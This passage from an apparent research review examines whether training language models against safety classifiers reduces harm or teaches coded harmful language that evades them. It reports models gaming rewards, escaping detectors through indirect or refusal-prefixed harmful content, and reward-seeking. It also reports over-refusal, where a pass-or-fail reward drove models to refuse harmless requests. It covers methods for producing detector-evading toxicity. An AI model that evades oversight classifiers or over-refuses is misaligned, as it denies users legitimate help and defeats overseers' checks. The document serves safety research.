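The history of the word "wait" supports this. Reasoning models often write it before correcting themselves, and many people thought reinforcement learning had taught the models to do this. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 training runs that started from models that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed rare in 17 of the runs. The word usually entered through training data. In a model that already used it about five times per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), one training recipe raised the rate to nearly 13. However, a model could solve the problems without writing "wait", so these runs don't show what happens when a reward depends on finding a new form.

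Studies of problem-solving test that more directly, because a model has to find a correct solution to earn the reward. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers per question, sometimes thousands, before and after training. In six comparisons, at most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were ones it had not solved before training. One model solved 48 questions for the first time after training but no longer solved 175 others, even though its typical answer had become more reliable.

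But the limit isn't absolute. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that when the reward first gave credit for partial progress, models learned strategies for problems they had never solved. A classifier's graded score might similarly reward partial progress toward a code. Researchers also disagree about whether training can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which it did, while in *Select and Improve* (2026) it did so only after the model had seen some combined examples.

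A coded harmful answer combines two abilities a model may already have, answering the request and writing indirectly. The code is most likely to consist of respellings and euphemisms from the internet, since training data contains many of them. A model would be much less likely to arrive at a new private vocabulary by chance.

### Who has to understand the answer

Fillies and colleagues describe algospeak as an attempt to reach a broad audience rather than to build a hidden community. That aim limits how far people can alter their words. During training, a model's only readers may be its graders. If the classifier is the sole grader, nobody has to understand the answer, and the KL penalty is the main thing keeping it close to ordinary language. If another model grades helpfulness, a successful code has to make sense to that grader and still get past the safety classifier. A wider gap in ability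 between the two graders leaves more room for such a code.

When language models write only for each other, their messages can become very hard for people to follow. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents (models that can take actions as well as write) treat a fictional alien. One agent saw the symptoms and the other had the instructions. Across 120 runs, the team varied the limit on message length and whether the agents could discuss their performance between rounds.

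With a tight limit on characters and time for discussion, the agents developed compressed languages that people couldn't understand. Their messages had an average perplexity of about 1,700, compared with 320 under a loose limit with no discussion. Perplexity measures how poorly a model of ordinary English predicts a text. Weaker models failed to develop a language but could learn an existing one. The pressure came from the limit on characters instead of a filter, and the agents learned from their conversations without any change to the underlying models. The result therefore shows what models can do when people don't need to read their messages, but it doesn't show what training against a classifier will produce.

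### Who updates the filter

Platforms revise their filters, and users respond with new codes. But developers often keep a training classifier fixed throughout a run. Once a model has found wording that a fixed classifier passes, it gains little by changing it again, so we should expect one shift instead of the increasingly elaborate spellings on Instagram. If developers retrained the classifier on the model's latest answers, the process would look more like moderation on platforms, with each round taking hours or days instead of weeks or months.

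Updating a judge helps only if the new version catches what the old one missed, which is not guaranteed. Lee and colleagues compared two versions of their commercial judge on responses that people had labelled. In one test set, the old version confidently passed 30 harmful responses and the new version passed 29. The two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of responses in each dataset.

### Simulated users and moderators

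In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate both sides of the contest between users and moderators. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now several generations old, played the users, and a keyword filter and a GPT-3.5 supervisor checked each exchange. When the supervisor found a violation, it stopped the conversation and explained why. The simulated users then revised their written strategies for the next round.

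In one game, each agent had to convey a number from 1 to 100 without discussing numbers. One with the number 58 described a seesaw balanced in mid-air to suggest something near the middle. GPT-4's conversations lasted as long by round 7 as GPT-3.5's did in round 17. In a simulated illegal pet trade, GPT-4 could consistently evade the supervisor after about 10 rounds and GPT-3.5 after about 25. In a forum discussion that needed ten accepted replies, GPT-4 eventually averaged 11.68 attempts and GPT-3.5 averaged 26.68.

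*Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger version. This simulation kept a pool of strategies, reused the successful ones more often and combined some to make new ones. Four models each played 15 trials of 50 rounds, with up to five exchanges per round, against a supervisor that never changed.

| Average exchanges completed per trial, out of a possible 250 | Conveying a four-digit password | Pet trade |
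|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 136.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 59.7 | 65.2 |
| Qwen-turbo | 50.8 | 50.5 |

The agents improved with practice, but even the best completed only about a third of the possible exchanges in the password game and just over half in the pet trade. They relied on metaphors and hints and rarely invented true code words. The team attributes this partly to training that favours conventional language. Forty human reviewers saw only successful GPT-4o conversations and gave them average scores of at least 3.4 out of 5 on most measures, including how clear the hidden meaning was.

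These agents had better feedback than either real users or a model in training, because the supervisor explained each violation. They also had a reason to evade the supervisor, because their instructions were to convey forbidden content without being detected. A model trained against a classifier may have no such incentive to convey the forbidden content. Neither study included agents that were free to change the subject, so neither shows how much of the evasion came from the filter and how much from the instructions.

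## What does the mathematics of training against a classifier predict?

The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has an exact formula. The formula gives the amounts of open and coded harm that would remain if training worked perfectly, so it is a useful baseline for judging real training runs.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let y be a possible answer to a prompt. The starting model gives it probability π0(y), the policy in training gives it probability π(y), and r(y) is its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe training as a search for the policy with the highest value of

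J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π0(y))

The symbol Σ means a sum over all possible answers, and log is the natural logarithm. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the policy from the starting model, and the positive number β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify moving a given distance. The best policy is

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

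Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x. Z is the sum of π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π0(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the first equation leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially the same proof. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the formula for π* as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

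For any two answers a and b, the formula implies

π*(a) / π*(b) = π0(a) / π0(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If a and b have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their relative odds don't change. An answer can therefore become more likely relative to another only by scoring higher. This doesn't hold without the KL penalty, because the best policy would then put all its probability on the top-scoring answers, even if there were only one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. In practice, it makes text less fluent and less varied.

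### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are benign, 9% are openly harmful and 1% contain coded harm. The classifier flags all the open harm and passes all the coded harm, so the missed amount is 1% and the missed share is 10%. Let β be 0.25. The table applies the formula to three reward schemes, all of which give benign answers a reward of 0.

| | Benign | Open harm | Coded harm (missed amount) | Total harm | Missed share |
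|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Penalty on open harm only | 98.7% | 0.18% | 1.10% | 1.3% | 86% |
| Smaller penalty on coded harm too | 99.7% | 0.18% | 0.15% | 0.33% | 45% |
| Penalty on open harm, plus a reward for any harmful content | 58.6% | 5.9% | 35.5% | 41.4% | 86% |

The first classifier gives open harm a reward of −1 and can't distinguish coded harm from benign text. The formula multiplies the probability of open harm by exp(−1/0.25), or about 0.018, and leaves the probabilities of coded harm and benign text unchanged. The three probabilities now add up to about 0.912, and dividing each by that total gives the percentages in the table. Total harm falls by almost nine tenths, but most of the remaining harm is coded.

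The coded harm rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, because training spreads the probability taken from open harm proportionally across the remaining answers. Even if open harm disappeared completely, coded harm would make up only 1 part in 91, which is still 1.1%. A developer could get the same distribution without training by discarding the answers the classifier flags and drawing new ones from the starting model. Strictly speaking, any rise in the missed amount is escape, but in practice this is concentration, since a test of 1,000 answers would find about 11 coded ones instead of 10. The rise is also a small case of what Soubki and colleagues call trait hitchhiking, because coded harm gains probability only by not being open harm.

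Suppose the classifier half-recognises the code and gives coded harm a reward of −0.5, which is not low enough to trigger a flag. The formula multiplies coded harm by exp(−2), or about 0.14, so the missed amount falls to 0.15%. The missed share still rises to 45%, because open harm falls much further. The missed amount falls only because the reward is graded. A pass-or-fail reward would treat the coded answers as harmless and give the result in the row above.

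In the last scheme, the classifier again cannot detect the code, but a second reward, such as one for helpfulness, adds 1 for any harmful content. The classifier's penalty cancels this for open harm, which keeps its original odds of 1 to 10 against benign text. Coded harm avoids the penalty, so the formula multiplies its original probability by exp(4), or about 55, before dividing by Z. It then makes up about 36% of all answers.

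This second reward makes the missed amount 32 times as large but leaves the missed share at 86%. It goes to open and coded harm alike, so it doesn't change the odds between them, which determine the missed share. The missed amount depends mainly on how coded harm scores compared with benign text.

The mathematics predicts that a classifier penalty alone mostly concentrates the model's output distribution. A model learns to evade the classifier only if a second incentive makes coded harmful text score higher than benign text. For a writer under moderation, the wish to discuss a restricted subject is that kind of incentive.

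### When the classifier itself provides the pull

A classifier's errors can also favour coded text over benign text. Suppose the reward is the classifier's probability that an answer is harmless, and it gives coded harm 0.99 but benign text 0.98, perhaps because the coded answers are blander. With β at 0.25, this difference raises the odds of coded harm relative to benign text by only 4%. With β at 0.001, it multiplies them by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the best policy would write coded harm more than 99% of the time.

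Lee and colleagues used that coefficient in their main runs, but that doesn't mean their models should have ended up there. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, the usual training algorithms only approximate the objective in the formula, so their coefficients don't correspond exactly to β. Lee and colleagues' runs were also probably too short to reach such an extreme policy. But a penalty this weak offers little protection against a small error that consistently favours coded text, and the outcome depends more on when training stops.

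Classifier errors can also reward nonsense, such as a string of random characters that scores better than any sensible answer. The KL penalty is much better at preventing this, because the starting model almost never writes such strings.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In machine learning, the measure is often a proxy reward, which stands in for something developers can't score directly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the range in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward.

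Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a true reward they could check easily, so they used a large reward model (a program that scores answers by how much people would like them) in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

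The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. The team described the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the proxy. In this formula, R peaks when log d equals a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level when d is e times its value at the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence there. Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. The curve for that method was R(d) = d (a − b d), with its own values of a and b. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

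The worked example produces a similar turn if the second reward is weaker, giving 0.5 for harmful content instead of 1. The next table shows the best policy in this case as β falls, which lets training move further from the starting model. Percentages are rounded.

| β | Open harm (flagged) | Coded harm (missed amount) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 1.7% | 7.3% |
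| 0.5 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.2% | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 62.2% | 62.3% |

Total harm falls and then rises steeply, because at first the removal of open harm outweighs the growth of coded harm. A count of flagged answers alone would show steady improvement in every row. Even an independent count of total harm would look encouraging down to a β of about 0.5, by which point the amount of missed harm has nearly tripled. If the penalty applies only to open harm, total harm instead keeps falling toward 1.1% however small β becomes. Concentration differs from overoptimisation because it never makes the true outcome worse.

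Random scoring errors don't explain the falling half of the curves. Suppose a proxy score is the gold score plus unrelated noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with equal spread. Selecting answers for a high proxy score then raises the gold score, but only half as much as the proxy score, because the other half of the proxy's gain is noise. Gao and colleagues conclude that either their proxies made a different kind of error or some other effect was involved. A blind spot for coded harm is a different kind of error, because it consistently favours particular answers.

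Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, as did more training data beyond about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the language model mattered less than the team expected. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence and had about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence against the idea that a bigger model automatically exploits a classifier more. But both were GPT-3 models, which are far weaker than current ones and didn't reason before answering.

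The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

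### When does a KL penalty fail?

Developers use the KL penalty partly to limit the damage from errors in the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it did so only in the way that stopping training sooner would. At any given distance from the starting model, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one but no better gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The result agrees with the table above, where a larger β keeps the policy in an earlier row but doesn't make coded harm any less rewarding.

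*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail more completely when rewards have heavy tails, meaning that enormous scores are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an answer that earns 1,000 points by mistake. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 1 point to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.006. If the mistaken score is a million points and its starting chance is one in a trillion, raising that chance to one in a million also adds about 1 point, at a KL divergence of only about 0.00001. With a heavy enough tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying almost identical to the starting model, even if its answers are no better.

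Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for short texts that one of the models would wrongly score highly. Writing the best of these 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In the worked example with the full second reward, moving coded harm from 1% to 36% takes a KL divergence of only about 1. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is for a single string and the second is for a whole category of answers. But it shows why a KL penalty protects a model better against nonsense than against a code it already writes occasionally.

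A reward with an upper limit can't have a heavy tail, so this particular failure can't occur when the reward is a classifier's probability of harmlessness. Escape is still possible, and it happens in the worked example even though no reward there exceeds 1.

Encouragingly, the paper also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true value grow without limit. The authors suspect that real errors violate the independence condition. A classifier with a blind spot certainly violates it, because the answers it overrates most are all harmful.

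### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes where perfect training would end and does not account for the limits of sampling. With β at 0.05, a code that earned 1 point more than benign text would make up more than 99% of the best policy's answers, even if the starting model wrote it only once in a million. A real run would probably never produce a code that rare, so training could not reinforce it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that test this limit by varying how often a model produces a chosen quotation before reinforcement learning rewards the model for it.

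Two other omissions appear in an equation for a single training step from *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026). In simplified form, it is

Δπ(i) = η · π(i) · Σ π(j) K(i, j) A(j) + noise

The left side is the change in the probability of answer i. On the right, η is the size of the learning step, the sum runs over all answers j, and A(j) measures how far answer j scored above or below average. K(i, j) measures how strongly training on answer j affects answer i.

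The noise arises because each step uses only a small batch of answers. Under the formula for the best policy, coded and benign answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. In a real run, coded answers might by chance appear in a few batches and become more common, or they might disappear. A small rise in the missed amount in a single run is therefore weak evidence of escape.

The carry-over between answers could matter more. The worked example assumes that a penalty on open harm doesn't change the odds between coded harm and benign text, but the same network produces all three. If the model responds to the penalty by learning to refuse harmful requests, coded harm will fall too, which is better than the formula predicts. If it learns to describe harmful things in milder words, coded harm will rise even without a second reward. Both paths would lead to the same best policy with unlimited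 training and a flexible enough model, but real runs stop earlier, so the path affects the result.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring those pressures, so that researchers can test explanations that have so far been mostly verbal. One prediction is that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many situations.

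For coded language, this suggests that training on more varied harmful prompts will produce fewer special codes and more of whichever general habit scores best. A substitute for one word helps only with prompts about one subject, so training on a thousand subjects rarely reinforces it. Refusing works for every subject, and so does a general habit of writing indirectly if the classifier tends to pass indirect answers. The framework doesn't predict whether the highest-scoring habit will be harmless.

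Another general strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and produces it. Such a model could search for a classifier's blind spot deliberately instead of finding it by chance. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even when it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over. The boundary between taking over and failing to is close to a straight line when initial rarity and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

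The experimental evidence for reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in training sided with the grader more often. The pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. The effect may depend on the model or how it was trained. Both experiments tested whose wishes a model follows, so they bear only indirectly on whether it would express harmful content in coded language.

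## What happened when language models were trained against safety classifiers?

Researchers have observed four outcomes when language models are trained against safety classifiers. A model can become cleaner, meaning that independent graders find less harm in its answers. It can become coded, meaning that the harm remains but takes forms the classifier passes. It can become degenerate, earning the reward with irrelevant or broken text. It can also become over-refusing, turning down harmless requests along with harmful ones. One run can produce several of these outcomes at once.

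### Training on the judge's probability

The most direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps. They used two reference models to identify harmful answers. Qwen3Guard scored every answer, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also assessed all the answers to harmful prompts. They counted a harmful answer as missed if their judge, Jev, assigned it less than a 7% probability of being harmful, and they compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299.

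In 11 runs, the reward on harmful prompts was Jev's probability that the answer was harmless. By Qwen3Guard's count, the missed amount fell in all 11 runs, with statistical significance in seven, but the missed share rose in nine. By gpt-oss's count, the missed amount fell in 10.

The table gives Qwen3Guard's figures for two Llama runs with each of three rewards. The two runs for each reward differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. The figures for all harm and for the missed amount are both percentages of the answers to harmful prompts.

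| Reward | All harm | Missed amount | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
| | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% |
| Probability, plus helpfulness on other prompts | 7.7% → 3.0% | 1.25% → 0.47% | 16% → 15% |
| | 13.2% → 1.7% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 11% → 28% |
| Pass or fail | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
| | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% |

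In both runs with the plain probability reward, the harm that the judge missed fell less than the harm it detected. The drops were 64% and 72% in one run, and 25% and 78% in the other. The judge therefore missed a larger share of the harm that remained, much as the restrictions on Instagram left a more severe minority of posts visible.

The formula for the best policy predicts that the amount of missed harm will rise slightly if the judge can't distinguish it from harmless text. Jev probably gave the harmful answers it passed slightly worse scores than harmless ones. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of each group of eight answers and divides by the spread, so even the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 can make the lower-scoring answer less likely. The model may also have learned to refuse harmful requests in general, which would reduce both the harm the judge misses and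 the harm it catches.

The models were also safer on an independent test, HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. Llama's rate fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in the other. But training also made Llama less useful. When another model compared answers to ordinary requests, it chose the trained Llama's answers over the original's only 23% and 34% of the time in the two runs.

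Adding a reward for helpfulness on the harmless and borderline prompts raised those figures to 59% and 53%, and the missed amount still fell. This agrees with the mathematics, in which a second reward causes escape only if harmful answers can receive it.

### Why a pass-or-fail reward did worse

Lee and colleagues trained Llama twice more with the pass-or-fail version of Jev's reward, and the missed amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points. Both rises were significant and gpt-oss also measured increases, so these runs meet the team's definition of escape. A developer who relied on HarmBench would have seen an improvement, because Llama satisfied about 16% and 17% of the harmful requests after the two runs, down from 28.7%.

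Once a model passes nearly every time, a pass-or-fail reward gives most groups of eight answers identical rewards, and the model learns nothing from those groups. If every answer had a 99% chance of passing, all eight would pass in about 92% of groups (0.99^8), which happens to match the share for Llama. The Qwen Team allowed for this in the safety training described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* by sampling eight answers to each prompt in advance and dropping prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe.

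When the pass-or-fail rewards in a group do differ, they differ by a full point. In the first 50 steps, the typical spread (standard deviation) within such a group was about 0.41 for the pass-or-fail reward and 0.06 for the probability reward. Lee and colleagues describe the pass-or-fail signals as sparse and large. Their size probably matters less than their sparseness, because the algorithm divides the rewards by their spread, which cancels most of the difference in scale. But dividing can't restore the detail lost at the threshold, so nothing pushes the model from doubtful answers toward clearly harmless ones.

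Sparse feedback explains why total harm fell so little, but not why missed harm rose. One possible cause, which no run isolates, is the reward on the other 60% of prompts, which in every run favoured answers that did not refuse. The harmful prompts provided little feedback to counter this, so the model may have learned to comply with them too. On XSTest, a test that includes safe requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusals of the safe ones fell from 8.0% to 4.8% and 2.8% in the pass-or-fail runs, but only to 6.0% and 7.2% with the probability reward. If this explanation is right, every run contained a second incentive of the kind that can cause escape according to the mathematics, and only the probability reward was strong enough to counter it.

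The team also tried using pass-or-fail verdicts from GPT-4o-mini as rewards, either for all answers to harmful prompts or only for those Jev was unsure about. These rewards raised the missed amount in all four Llama runs and lowered it in all four Qwen runs, but none of the changes was significant. The team never trained Qwen on the pass-or-fail version of Jev's reward, so the evidence that this version causes escape comes from two runs of one model.

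The rise was significant only on medical and mental health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on the remaining prompts. However, health prompts made up only a tenth of the harmful prompts, so the others contributed over 60% of the total rise. The team made this split after seeing the results. gpt-oss's judgments showed no significant change on health prompts, so part of the rise may reflect how Qwen3Guard judges medical answers.

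These results do not show that Llama invented a code. Lee and colleagues measured how much harm the judge missed and on which subjects, but they did not analyse the wording of the harmful responses, and medical advice can be harmful in ordinary words.

### A different judge

Two further Llama runs used WildGuard, the open safety classifier, to provide the reward, and the reference models gave different results. Measured with Qwen3Guard, the missed amount barely changed and stayed below 0.3%. Measured with gpt-oss, it rose from 1.18% to 1.54% in one run and from 0.95% to 2.01% in the other, but only the second rise was significant. In that run, the missed share measured with gpt-oss was 10% early in training and 66% later.

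Most of the answers behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. This is closer to coded language than anything in the runs with Jev, since the harmless opening may be why the classifier rarely labelled them unsafe. It still isn't algospeak, because any reader could understand the content that followed.

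Other tests don't settle which reference model was right. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, both trained models scored worse than the original Llama (0.046 and 0.031, compared with 0.018), which supports gpt-oss. But on HarmBench, they scored much better. If the team had used only Qwen3Guard, they would have found no sign of escape.

### How much of the missed harm was real?

All these counts depend on which answers a reference model labels harmful. As a check, two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs trained with the probability reward. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these answers that Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for eight of the 60 (13.3%), and for two of the 18 among them that Qwen3Guard had called unsafe. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference models overstated the amount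 of confidently missed harm seven- to ninefold.

The two people often disagreed as well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.21. At least one of them labelled a third of the 60 answers harmful, but they never both gave that label to an answer Jev had confidently passed. Many apparent blind spots may be borderline cases on which careful people disagree.

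The audit sampled only the end of training, so it can correct the estimated level of missed harm but not the trend. If Qwen3Guard's false alarms became rarer during training, its count of missed harm could fall while the true amount stayed the same or grew. The audit also left out the runs with the pass-or-fail and WildGuard rewards, so no human check has confirmed either case of escape.

The models' behaviour also varied widely within a run. In one run where GPT-4o-mini supplied the verdicts, Llama satisfied 73% of the HarmBench requests at step 100 and 1.7% at step 200. Testing a single checkpoint can therefore be very misleading about a reward's effect.

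### Shared blind spots

Before training any models, Lee and colleagues tested whether a second classifier would catch what the first one misses, using 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of them and never confidently flagged a harmless answer. At the same level of selectivity, Llama-Guard-3 missed 29 of the 267 and WildGuard missed 33.

Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30 answers that Jev missed, and WildGuard missed 16. If the classifiers made their mistakes independently, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about 3 (30 × 29/267) and WildGuard about 4. Lee and colleagues also cite Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who found that cheap language-model judges repeated over 85% of the most confident errors of classifiers like Jev.

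A more capable judge may not help much either. In the whole human audit, Jev confidently passed ten answers whose final label was harmful. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged the same one. Either much stronger models also miss most of the harmful answers that Jev misses, or some of the human labels were wrong, which is plausible because the two people never agreed that any of these answers was harmful. Ten answers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

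In the test before training, raising Jev's confidence threshold from 93% to 99% cut the share of harmful answers it confidently missed from 11.2% to 1.9%, but would have raised the share of all answers sent to a stronger judge from 19% to 63%. In the human audit, GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful answers on which Jev had low confidence, but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

### What happens when a reward favours harmful text

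In red-teaming studies, researchers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Two of these studies tested rewards with and without an incentive to produce harmful text, so they are a good test of whether a classifier penalty alone produces coded harm.

The older study, *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023), first trained a 13-billion-parameter model to give toxic replies. It then applied reinforcement learning with a penalty from a toxicity classifier, a reward for implicit toxicity (harm expressed without openly abusive words), or both. People labelled the replies, and the study tested how well five classifiers detected the toxic ones. The last column of the table is this reference's own calculation, the toxic share multiplied by the average missed share.

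| Training reward | Toxic replies | Average missed share | Missed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.0% | 76.7% | about 41% |
| Classifier penalty only | 20.9% | 86.3% | about 18% |
| Reward for implicit toxicity only | 54.6% | 81.8% | about 45% |
| Both | 58.8% | 86.6% | about 51% |

The classifier penalty alone more than halved the amount of toxic replies that the classifiers missed. Toxic replies that they could detect fell even faster, from about 13% of all replies to 3%, so missed replies made up a larger share of the toxic replies that remained. This is concentration again, in a model that began with far more harm than Lee and colleagues' models did. The amount of missed toxic replies rose above its starting level only when the researchers rewarded implicit toxicity.

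As in the worked example, the missed share was almost the same with the penalty alone as with both rewards, but the missed amount was nearly three times as large with both rewards.

*Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in Chinese with a newer model. The starting model had also learned to write toxic replies. One reward came from a detector that labelled each reply safe or toxic. The other, called a quality reward, favoured natural text with an indirect harmful meaning. The missed shares below are averages for three detectors, and the missed amounts are again calculated for this reference.

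| Training reward | Toxic replies | Average missed share | Missed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 47.9% | about 25% |
| Detector reward only | 9.6% | not reported | at most 9.6% |
| Quality reward only | 52.8% | 53.1% | about 28% |
| Both | 77.5% | 59.1% | about 46% |

When trained with the detector reward alone, the model often produced irrelevant or abnormal text that passed the detector without conveying anything harmful. So few of its replies were toxic that Kang and colleagues did not report what share of them the detectors missed. Even if the detectors had missed all of them, there would have been far fewer missed toxic replies than at the start.

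Both studies support the prediction that a classifier penalty teaches a model to express harm in coded language only when something else favors harmful text. The tests were fairly demanding because both starting models wrote toxic replies more than half the time, yet the classifier reward still reduced the harm that detectors missed. An ordinary developer would not reward indirect harm on purpose, but rewarding a model for satisfying every request could have a similar effect on harmful prompts.

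In a wider test, Kang and colleagues ran two commercial moderation services and five language models as detectors on replies from the model trained with both rewards. On average, the detectors missed 68% of the toxic replies, ranging from 42% for DeepSeek-R1 to 90% for Tencent's moderation service. They also missed between 52% and 60% of the toxic posts in five public collections, so they were weak even on text that did not come from a model trained to evade them. Altering the characters in the replies as a final step raised the average miss rate by only about one point, to 69.5%, which suggests that indirect meaning caused these detectors much more trouble than respelling did.

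### Cleaner by whose measure?

Training a model against a classifier nearly always improves the model's score on that classifier. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a small model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then trained it to prefer the reply that a classifier scored as least toxic. The share of replies rated toxic fell from 23% to 11%, but the same classifier did the final scoring, so the same drop could appear if the model had learned to write toxic replies that the classifier misses. Detectors that read the model's internal activity also recognised toxicity less well after this training than after training against such a detector. Wehner and Fritz ran each method once, tested it on 100 prompts, and describe the results as noisy.

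*IF-GUIDE* (2025) offers better evidence that the model's output became less toxic, because it used a classifier built to recognise implicit toxicity such as stereotyping. The measured probability of implicit toxicity was 0.563 for the original model, 0.406 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.278 when a reward model steered the model's word choice during generation. The scores should have risen if these methods had only replaced open insults with subtler toxicity.

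Earlier research on this problem was called detoxification. Most of it used classifiers to filter a model's training data, discard its worst outputs or steer its choice of words, rather than to reward the model during training. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) compared several of these methods, and human raters confirmed that the treated models were less toxic.

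However, after the strongest treatments, people judged most of the outputs with high toxicity scores to be harmless. In one model, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Once a method has removed most of the real insults, misjudged harmless texts make up a larger share of what the classifier still flags. Lowering the scores further may then remove mainly harmless text.

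### Refusals and lost subjects

A model can also satisfy a classifier by refusing harmless requests. The clearest case is the Qwen Team's pass-or-fail reward, which raised refusals to 96.6% in one setting. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones. The model's scores in mathematics and programming hardly changed, so it had kept its abilities but stopped using them on requests that looked risky.

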